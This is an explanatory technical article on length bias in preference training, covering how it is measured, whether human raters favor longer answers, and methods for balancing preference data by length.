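# Balancing preference data by length, and why reward models may still favor longer answers

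## What is length bias, and how is it measured?

Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. In language models trained on human preferences, it can appear in people's judgments, in the scoring model that developers fit to those judgments, or in the final model's answers. Models often write much longer answers after this training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model to answer open questions, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

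One test question asked why adults do not roll out of bed. Before training, the model answered with a single sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote seven sentences, adding discomfort, fear of injury, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The second answer is fuller but not clearly better.

### How preference training works

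Developers start with an SFT model, a language model that has had supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They then collect preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$ and two answers, one labeled as chosen ($y_w$) and the other as rejected ($y_l$). The labels may come from a paid rater, from forum upvotes, or from prompting a model to write one helpful answer and one deliberately unhelpful one.

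Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, $r(x,y)$. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training minimizes the loss

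$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

so the loss falls whenever the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one grows. Length does not appear in the formula. If chosen answers happen to be longer, though, a higher score for longer answers lowers the loss, just as a higher score for correct ones does.

The loss also depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons determine scores only up to an arbitrary shift for each prompt, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. This shift matters a good deal when measuring length bias.

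In the last stage developers train the policy, the language model that is to produce the answers. It begins as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to a stock of prompts and receives a score for each. An optimization algorithm then shifts its probabilities towards answers that scored well. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network: the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the others in the group. Both pursue the same objective:

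$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could learn to produce strange text that scores well.

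The objective has a known solution, $\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For two answers to the same prompt, the odds become

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose a reward model scores a longer answer 0.1 points above a shorter one. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the longer answer wins 52.5% of the time. With the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues use, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{2.5}$, or about twelve. A run of a few hundred steps may not reach that optimum, but the calculation shows how a small difference in reward can lead to a large change in behavior.

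Best-of-n selection and direct preference optimization (DPO) are simpler ways to use preference data. In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This requires no further training, so it is an easy way to see what a reward model selects for. DPO drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's.

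### Bias, or a reasonable liking for fuller answers?

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a paper on causal methods for reward modeling, describes length bias as the tendency of reward models to favor longer responses because of spurious correlations in the training data. This definition includes one explanation for the bias. Length bias can also be defined as a preference for longer responses beyond what their content justifies, which leaves the cause open but requires some idea of how much preference the content justifies.

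Some preference for longer answers is probably justified. A summary that covers the main points, or an explanation that gives its evidence, takes more words than a vague reply, and users sometimes ask for detail. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) try to make scores independent of length, but when discussing the limits of their method, they leave open whether human preferences are completely uncorrelated with length. The goal of training also matters. When Singhal and colleagues trained one reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell slightly with length, perhaps because a brief refusal is usually harmless.

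A correction can therefore remove so much of the preference for length that good long answers lose out. Lamparth and colleagues trace one form of this overcorrection to the fact that length partly reflects how comprehensive an answer is. If developers subtract everything that correlates with length, they also remove some of the preference for quality.

The cleanest test of length bias uses counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer edited to differ in length while keeping the content as constant as possible. Any difference in score is then hard to justify by content. Such pairs take effort to make because cutting words tends to cut information too. More common measures use answers as people or models wrote them, and these measures cannot on their own separate length bias from a justified preference for longer answers.

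### The measures, on a small example

This table uses invented numbers for four answers to each of two prompts, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "How does a vaccine work?" A rater ranked the answers to each prompt, with 1 as the best, and a reward model scored them.

| Prompt | Answer | Length in tokens | Reward score | Rater's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | A1 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Capital | A2 | 40 | 7 | 1 |
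| Capital | A3 | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Capital | A4 | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| Vaccine | B1 | 220 | 1 | 4 |
| Vaccine | B2 | 240 | 4 | 1 |
| Vaccine | B3 | 260 | 2 | 2 |
| Vaccine | B4 | 280 | 3 | 3 |

Four answers make six pairs, so the table holds twelve preference pairs.

The longer-answer rule always predicts that the longer answer is the preferred one, and its accuracy shows how well length alone predicts the labels. Here it is right on six of the twelve pairs, or 50%, so this rater shows no overall preference for longer answers. On WebGPT, the collection of human-rated answers that the question about rolling out of bed comes from, Singhal and colleagues found an accuracy of 55.7%. The rule's accuracy describes only the labels, so a figure above 50% may come from careless raters or from longer answers that really were better.

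To examine the reward model, one can split the pairs by which answer is longer. In the example the model agrees with the rater on all six pairs whose chosen answer is longer, and on only three of the six whose chosen answer is shorter. Its overall accuracy of 75% conceals the gap. Zhao and colleagues computed the same split for two reward models on dialogue data from the AI company Anthropic, in which the chosen answer is the longer one in 58% of test pairs:

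| Reward model built on | All pairs | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |

On pairs where the rater chose the shorter answer, the Gemma model did slightly worse than chance. Even a sensible model would do somewhat better on the larger group, where the rater chose the longer answer, because any predictor with incomplete information leans towards the more common outcome. But a gap of more than thirty points is a lot to explain with a 58 to 42 split.

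The reward-length correlation measures whether scores tend to rise or fall with length, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can be computed among the answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts (within-prompt), or computed over all the answers together (pooled). In the example, the within-prompt Pearson correlation is 0.8 for the capital prompt and 0.4 for the vaccine prompt. The average is 0.6, which suggests that the reward model favors longer answers. The pooled correlation over all eight answers is −0.79, which suggests that the model penalizes length.

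The calculation is correct. The answers about vaccines are much longer than those about Canberra and also score lower, and this difference between the prompts outweighs the relation between length and score within each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues give the general result for regression, which is that a pooled estimate of how much a reward depends on length mixes the relation among answers to the same prompt with the relation between the averages of different prompts. This mixing is especially likely to affect estimates for length, because some questions call for longer answers than others.

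The Bradley-Terry loss also leaves the overall level of each prompt's scores undetermined. These levels are not necessarily pure noise. In the tests reported in *Poolwise* (2026), a prompt's mean score correlated with its mean human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers, but only at 0.08 to 0.24 on Reddit posts. The prompt can still have a large effect on the score. When the answer was kept fixed, swapping one wrong prompt for another changed the score about as much as swapping the answer did.

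The within-prompt figure is the relevant one for predicting what a policy will do. Best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does by construction, and any shift that applies to a whole prompt cancels out of the formula for the optimal odds. On the invented data, best-of-four picks A4 and B2, which average 160 tokens. An answer drawn at random averages 150, so selection makes answers longer, although one would expect shorter answers from the pooled correlation.

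Lamparth and colleagues found that pooled and within-prompt correlations can disagree in practice. They applied a published correction, which estimates how scores change with length and removes the trend, to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions for chat models, the average size of the pooled correlation dropped from 0.316 to 0.037, which suggests the correction worked. Within prompts, however, the four state-of-the-art models all ended with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before the correction.

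Published figures are often pooled across prompts. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early description of the problem, plotted scores against lengths for 4,000 SFT outputs together. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overall rank correlations between length and score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, of 0.37 for a model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for one from the Skywork series. Length and score are related in these data, but the pooled figures don't measure how much of the relation lies within prompts.

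Length bias can also be measured among answers to the same prompt. *Beyond Reward Hacking* samples 50 answers to each prompt, ranks them by score and takes the average length at each rank. *PIKA* (2025), which introduces a synthetic training set, measures how often the highest-scoring of five candidates is also the longest. This happened in 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, and the pooled correlation between length and score was 0.31. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That may well be right, but the longest answer would score highest in only 20% of prompts by chance, so the result is also evidence of a preference for longer answers.

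Correlations have two further limits. A Pearson correlation measures how closely the data fit a straight line, but the relation between length and score may be curved. In the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted, scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly. A correlation also doesn't measure how much the score changes with each token. If every additional token added exactly a thousandth of a point, the correlation would be 1, but the effect on the policy would depend on how that thousandth compares with $\beta$.

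The last measure is the length change from the SFT model, which is the average length of the policy's answers minus that of the SFT model's answers to the same prompts. Users notice this change, but a cap on the number of tokens can hide part of it, and it doesn't show whether the extra text was useful. Two other measures help to fill these gaps. The first is the non-length reward gain. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins of 20 tokens and calculated how much the average reward rose within the bins, where length hardly varies. On WebGPT this gain was 0.02 points out of a total of 0.82, so almost all of the improvement in reward came from moving to longer answers. The second, used for judged quality, is the length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons a policy wins after a statistical adjustment for the judge's preference for longer answers.

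### Three places where the bias could start

In the WebGPT data, always picking the longer answer matches the preference label 55.7% of the time. The reward model fitted to that data has an average within-prompt correlation of 0.72 between reward and length, and the policy's answers more than double in length. There are three competing explanations for how a modest preference for longer answers in the labels leads to a large change in the policy's behavior.

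Label bias means that the preference labels already contain the bias. Raters favor longer answers for their length alone, or because they take length as a sign of effort, and training on their labels passes this preference on. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others that fit the data equally well. Length is easier to detect in a text than factual accuracy, so a reward model might learn to favor length even when the labels only weakly support it. Amplification by optimization means that optimizing the policy turns a small length preference in the reward into a large change in the policy's answers, much as a lead of 0.1 became odds of twelve to one in the earlier example. Singhal and colleagues note that earlier work had largely dismissed the growth in length as an artifact of PPO.

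Balancing the data can help tell these sources apart. Suppose developers select preference pairs so that the longer answer wins as often as it loses at every length difference, then rerun the whole pipeline. If only one source caused the length bias, they should see the following results.

| Only source | Reward model fitted to balanced data | Policy trained on its scores |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Within-prompt correlation falls to whatever the content justifies; accuracy becomes similar whether the chosen answer is longer or shorter | Length stays near that of the SFT model, apart from growth that the content warrants |
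| Inductive bias | Correlation stays clearly positive; accuracy remains higher when the chosen answer is longer | Answers still grow, roughly as much as before |
| Amplification by optimization | Correlation is small before balancing and small after it | Answers still grow a great deal as long as a trace of length preference remains; the growth depends on $\beta$ and the amount of training more than on the data |

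All three sources may contribute at once, and the WebGPT figures don't rule this out. Raters might slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model might exaggerate that preference because length is easy to learn, and PPO might amplify it further. Balancing would then weaken the correlation between length and reward without removing it, and the policy's answers would still grow, but by less than before. Results can also vary by dataset. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues balanced, one still produced a reward model whose scores correlated strongly with length.

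## Do raters prefer longer answers, and are they mistaken when they do?

In many preference datasets, the longer answer wins more often than it loses, but the rater was not always a person. The three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied were labeled in quite different ways.

WebGPT comes from an OpenAI project that trained a model to write long answers to open questions using a web browser. In each of its 19,600 comparisons, a person judged two answers to the same question. Stack consists of technical questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen, though voters may not have compared the two answers or even read both. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrast distillation) uses no judge. A language model answers each prompt twice, once with an addition to the prompt, such as a request for unhelpful output. The answer to the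 altered prompt counts as rejected, regardless of its quality.

| Dataset | What decides the label | Pairs | Average answer in tokens | Accuracy of the longer-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | A person's judgment | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Number of upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | The prompt behind each answer | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% |

The highest figure, 63.1%, comes from the dataset without raters. It reflects how the answers were generated rather than anyone's preference, because a model apparently writes less when the prompt asks it to be unhelpful. Upvotes do express human opinion, but they probably also depend on how early an answer appeared and how many people saw it. Only WebGPT records the choices of paid judges, and there picking the longer answer beats a coin toss by less than six percentage points. With almost 20,000 pairs, that lead is not due to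 chance, but it is modest, since the judges still preferred the shorter answer in 44 of every 100 pairs.

Human raters also chose the longer answer more often in other datasets. In the Anthropic dialogue data from the previous section, the chosen answer was longer in 58% of test pairs. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) compared the top-ranked answer with the runner-up in 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The two answers were almost equal in length in 223 pairs. In the rest, the longer answer won 1,894 times and lost 1,083 times, a win rate of 64%.

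### Adjusting for length after the vote

Singhal and colleagues note that Stiennon and colleagues had reported the growth in length by 2020, in their work on summarization. Some early evaluations still did not correct for it. AlpacaEval's developers randomized the order of the two answers from the start but did not adjust for length because they had found similar biases in humans, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Later corrections take the votes or judgments as they are and try to estimate how much length contributed.

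The best-known correction of human votes concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In August 2024 its operators wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Their analysis, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), estimates each model's strength together with a coefficient for each style feature, namely length and the use of markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold type). A model's adjusted strength excludes the estimated effects of these features, and the adjustment changed the ranking. According to Arena, the leaderboard's current operator, length was the dominant style factor and markdown was secondary.

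Other leaderboards have since added similar controls. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which ranks models by user votes from 2025, adjusts for length, markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

These adjustments describe an association in the votes. When Arena later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers, as *sentiment control*, it warned that the analysis was observational and that a positive tone might go together with better answers. The same is true of length, because if a model's longer answers also tend to be its better ones, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality.

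Dubois and colleagues describe their own correction in more detail, and it shows what such a method holds fixed. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. The tested model $m$ answers each of them, and so does a baseline $b$, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, so no human takes part. To its judgments they fitted a logistic regression with three terms:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta\ell/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

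The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between their answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is three standard deviations longer gains hardly more than one that is two standard deviations longer. The third term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline.

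To obtain the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other two, and average over the instructions. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the tested model if both answers had the same length.

The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Before the correction, asking a GPT-4 preview model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, and asking it for concise answers lowered the rate to 22.9%. Afterward, the two figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, moved up the ranking. One GPT-4 version from 2023 rose 20 places, while open models trained with RLHF dropped the most. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, measured over 38 models, increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

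This last result is indirect evidence about human raters. The Arena ranking in that comparison came from ordinary votes, which would reflect any preference the voters had for length. If they had valued length as much as the GPT-4 judge did, we would expect the judge's agreement with the ranking to fall when length was removed from its decisions. Agreement rose instead, which suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people do. The evidence is weak, since the comparison covered only 38 models and the improvement had a p-value of 0.07.

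Dubois and colleagues also tried to break their method. They cut GPT-4 outputs down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost every short answer was now bad, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted high win rates at equal length. The altered outputs won 3.7% of comparisons before the correction and 25.9% after it. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. Nobody truncates answers like this in ordinary use, but such regressions can still confuse the effects of length and quality when short answers tend to be poor.

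### Fuller answers can deserve to win

Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judgments mainly through the amount of information in an answer. They propose that the quality $Q$ of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$, as an annotator $e$ perceives it, has two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x)$$

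Desirability, $D$, covers correctness, consistency, the absence of toxic language and other qualities that do not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which tends to rise with the number of words.

They tested the split mostly with GPT-4 as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail did far worse than the originals despite having about the same entropy. But when the prompt asked GPT-4 for a comprehensive answer, the result beat the original, and the original beat a concise version. Win rates did not keep rising with length. Against original answers of about 364 words, answers of about 708 words won 71% of the time, and answers of about 913 words won 67%.

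So this judge does not reward length itself. It is less clear whether the additional information was useful, because entropy does not distinguish useful facts from irrelevant ones. The answers with unrelated detail show this, since they had similar entropy but a different win rate.

Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, which avoids the regression by comparing answers of similar length. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, one for each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words, and each test answer is compared with a reference in its own range. Hu and colleagues then asked 25 people from the tech industry with expertise in language models to judge the same comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under three prompts. "Enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

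| Answer style | Humans, usual references | GPT-4 judge, usual references | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | Humans, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

From concise to detailed answers, the win rate rose by 51 points with human raters and by 50 with the GPT-4 judge. These raters penalized brevity about as much as the judge did, which does not fit well with the idea that the judge favors length more than people do. The results may differ because the two studies compare different things. The Arena correlation concerns a ranking of different models, some of which had perhaps learned to score well with a GPT-4 judge by writing longer answers. Here the same model shortened its own answers, and it presumably left things out.

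Hu and colleagues seem too harsh in treating the gap between the length-controlled rate and the human rate as a failure of the regression. The regression predicts the outcome at equal length, while the raters in the first column saw answers of unequal length. Their votes on references of similar length are a fairer comparison. Against those votes, the regression is off by about six points for concise answers, instead of 24. It is still almost ten points too low for the enhanced answers, so it probably removes some credit that people would give at equal length.

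The last column also shows how much the raters' verdict depends on length. Concise answers won almost three times as often against references of about the same length, but they still lost most comparisons. The length ranges are 200 words wide, so a concise answer could still be much shorter than its reference, and it may have covered less even at the same length.

How long an answer people want also seems to depend on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked at four Reddit forums in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The correlation between human ratings and answer length differed noticeably across the forums. A single length correction for all questions would then correct too much for some and too little for others.

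Their further division into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" questions is weaker evidence. They illustrate it with a plausible contrast between requests for a simple explanation, where readers supposedly like detail, and a narrow question about what makes garlic taste spicy. In the data, however, they count a pair as length-sensitive if the longer answer won and length-neutral if the shorter one won. Because the two groups are defined by the preference labels, they can't be used to determine which kinds of question call for long answers.

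*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instructs its human annotators to rate verbosity relative to the length they would expect from the prompt, so two answers of the same length can get different ratings if their prompts differ. But the prompt often leaves the expected length open. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. Someone listening to a voice assistant probably wants a few sentences. A rater must guess from the prompt alone which length the user wants, and guessing the longer one is not exactly a mistake.

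### When the extra words add nothing

The most direct evidence that raters are mistaken would be a preference for padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for this preference using counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o answered 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. It was then told to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, and afterwards to shorten the long version. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so any traces that rewriting leaves should affect both.

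Three people recruited through Prolific judged each pair. They could declare a tie, and they had to justify their choice in writing. Of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, the majority preferred the longer version in 30 (33.7%). These raters therefore tended to count added length against an answer, whereas reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of cases.

The raters often disagreed with one another. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a three-to-nothing vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. On this scale, agreement on the length pairs was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features they studied, which implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. The result of 30 against 59 is still hard to attribute to chance, but the preference for the shorter version was evidently not strong.

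The result also may not apply to preference data in general. One of their examples turns a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a long one about "muscular fortification" and cortisol. The longer sentence adds a few details, such as jogging for 30 minutes a day, so the content is not quite the same. It is also clumsier, and raters may have objected to its style. The raters also worked under favorable conditions. They were paid for about four minutes per submission, asked to read closely, and limited to three judgments per study. In Hu and colleagues' study, each rater made about 160 comparisons for every set of answers. Someone who reads that many might well take length as a sign of effort, but neither study varied the workload, so we can't tell whether it explains the difference in their results.

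Language models fail this kind of test. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave them two types of pair. In one, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter without adding facts, and in the other it was more complete. A judge that favored only length would choose the longer answer in both types, while a judge of quality would choose it only in the second. Three of the judge models responded to both quality and length. They picked the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases but also leaned towards the empty expansions, with a bias of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means indifference. Human raters could take the same test, which would be more informative than padded pairs alone because it would also show whether they prefer the more complete answer.

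Raters can also go wrong by failing to check what a longer answer adds. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, crowd workers, experts and language models compared machine-written answers that contained deliberate flaws, and the results suggest too much leniency towards factual errors. Each additional claim in a longer answer is another chance to be wrong. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reports, citing earlier work, that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies and that human evaluators may miss them on difficult tasks. A rater could therefore mistakenly prefer a longer answer for its extra information, even without caring about length itself.

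In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones but tended to score lower on the criteria that matter for safety. This held for both short and long case descriptions. Longer answers can evidently win without being safer, whoever judges the pairs. The winners may have been better in other respects, such as clarity, so the finding does not show that they won because of their length.

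### What the labels alone can settle

Suppose that raters respond both to a difference in quality between two answers, $\Delta q$, and to a difference in length, $\Delta\ell$:

$$P(\text{first answer chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + g\,\Delta\ell)$$

The weight $g$ is the length bias, which is zero for fair raters. Suppose also that quality tends to rise with length, so that $\Delta q = k\,\Delta\ell$ plus variation unrelated to length. Substituting this into the formula gives length a total weight of $ak + g$. We can estimate this sum from a dataset of answers and labels, but we can't separate the justified part, $ak$, from the biased part, $g$.

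The WebGPT accuracy of 55.7% has at least two possible explanations. Raters may have been perfectly fair, and longer answers may really have been better in 55.7% of pairs. Alternatively, length and quality may have been unrelated, and raters may have automatically chosen the longer answer in 11.4% of pairs and ignored length in the rest. More labels of the same kind would make the figure more precise without making either explanation more likely.

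Labels do show how well length predicts the choice, whether it predicts better for some topics than for others, and how often raters agree. If no human chose between the answers, human judgment can also be ruled out as the cause of a length imbalance. Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer across 14 widely used preference datasets, and they interpret this as a length bias in human labeling. But a reward model labeled at least one of the 14. As with RLCD, an imbalance in such data is a poor guide to what people like.

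Separating $g$ from $ak$ requires an independent measure of quality or pairs in which quality stays fixed. The Prolific experiment held quality fixed, and its results suggest that $g$ is zero or even negative for padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues also checked 2,500 ordinary pairs from Skywork, a mixture of preference datasets, and found that length had about the same relation to the labels there as in their edited pairs, so that collection does not seem to favor longer answers. If the WebGPT judges also disliked padding, their slight preference for longer answers would have to come from what those answers contained, or from what the judges believed they contained. But the WebGPT judges were different people reading much longer texts, and nobody has given them the edited pairs.

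## How is preference data balanced by length, and what does that do to the labels?

Developers can correct for length before training by changing which preference pairs the reward model learns from. The usual procedures need only the labels and the length of each answer, so they take almost no compute. But they use no measure of quality, so they can't distinguish a dataset whose raters liked padding from one whose longer answers were better.

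### Equal numbers in every bin

Singhal and colleagues balance a dataset by making its length differences symmetric:

1. For each pair, subtract the length of the rejected answer from the length of the chosen one. A result of +20 means that the longer answer won by 20 tokens, and −20 means that it lost.
2. Sort the pairs into bins 10 tokens wide.
3. Compare each bin with its mirror image, for example the pairs around +20 with the pairs around −20.
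4. Discard pairs from the fuller of the two bins until both hold the same number.

After balancing, picking the longer answer matches the label about half the time, whether the length difference is small or large. Every remaining pair keeps its original label.

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, describe almost the same procedure for ChatGLM, a chat service from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Their Bucket-Based Length Balancing groups pairs with similar absolute length differences into buckets. Within each bucket, they equalize the number of pairs in which the better answer is longer and the number in which the worse answer is longer. This description is consistent with either deleting surplus pairs or repeating scarce ones. They had 221,866 human comparisons, with answers averaging 268 tokens, so the method is practical well beyond the scale of an academic experiment.

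Developers who generate their own labels can balance even earlier. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a model ranks its own answers by its implicit reward, with a length penalty that lowers the reward of long answers before the winners are chosen. The penalty reduced the average length difference between winners and losers from 1,031 characters to −21. An average near zero doesn't guarantee balance in every bin, though, because a few very long losers can offset many slightly longer winners. The penalty also changes the labels, whereas subsampling only removes some of them.

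### Partial balancing and a length penalty

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the data more balanced by length, though not necessarily fully balanced. Each label in their data reflects a single criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. They train small reward models on these labels and use the models to select pairs for DPO.

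For each criterion, let $f^+$ be the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as long as the rejected one, and $f^-$ the share in which it is shorter. The training sample then contains the first group in the proportion

$$\hat f^{+} = \frac{e^{f^{+}/\tau}}{e^{f^{+}/\tau}+e^{f^{-}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that the developers set. If the original split is 60 to 40, a temperature of 1 gives 55 to 45, and higher temperatures come closer to an even split. Low temperatures do the opposite. Below about 0.49 the sample becomes more lopsided than the original data, and at 0.1 the longer answer wins 88% of the time. The formula also has no bins, so the longer answer could still win most of the pairs with a large length difference if it loses enough of the others.

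Zhang, Liu and colleagues combine this sampling with a length penalty in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\rho\,\Delta\mathrm{len}\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta\mathrm{len}$ is the chosen answer's length minus the rejected answer's, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. When they later use the reward model to compare two answers, they again subtract $\rho\,\Delta\mathrm{len}$ from the difference in scores.

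With the penalty as printed, the value of $\rho$ would not change the corrected comparison if the reward model were free to learn any effect of length. This is because training fits the whole expression inside $\sigma$ to the labels, and the later comparison uses that same expression. The penalty may still matter in practice because it changes where training starts, and one pass over 30% of the pairs may not be enough to undo that change. In one of the paper's experiments, the final policy's win rate was 11.7% without the penalty, 13.8% with $\rho = 0.001$ and 11.9% with $\rho = 0.1$.

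### Dropping pairs that length gives away

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, first measured how much length reveals about the labels. Their measure, usable information, is the number of bits by which an input reduces a particular model's uncertainty about the label. In the Stanford Human Preferences data, taken from Reddit, the full text of both answers gave a small language model 0.117 bits, and the difference in length alone gave it 0.066 bits. When they repeated the shorter answer until both were equally long, the text still provided 0.031 bits. In the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, the length difference provided 0.037 bits, which suggests that length predicts upvotes better than it predicts the choices of paid raters.

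They then removed every Reddit pair in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other. This cut the data from 199,000 pairs to 110,000, and a model trained on the remaining pairs wrote answers about half as long with almost no loss of accuracy. The filter uses the ratio of the lengths, so it removes a 60-token answer paired with a 20-token one but keeps a 540-token answer paired with a 500-token one. Singhal and colleagues' bins treat those two pairs alike, since both differ by 40 tokens.

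This filter removes pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, which is the part of the data where length best predicts the label. It removes them whichever answer won, so it doesn't balance the data, and the longer answer may still win most of the remaining pairs.

Singhal and colleagues also tried a filter that doesn't use length. They trained a reward model and recorded its confidence on each pair, defined as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, averaged over several passes through the data. In the version they report, they kept the low-confidence pairs, about half of the data, and trained a new reward model on them. They thought a group of easy pairs might be causing the model to rely on length. This filter also discards easy pairs in which the better answer was obvious for other reasons.

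### Reweighting instead of discarding

A developer can also keep every pair and change how much each one counts in the loss. If the longer answer wins 600 pairs in a bin and loses 400, a weight of two thirds on each of the 600 gives both outcomes the same total weight. On average, the loss is the same as after deleting 200 of those 600 pairs at random, but the model still trains on all 1,000.

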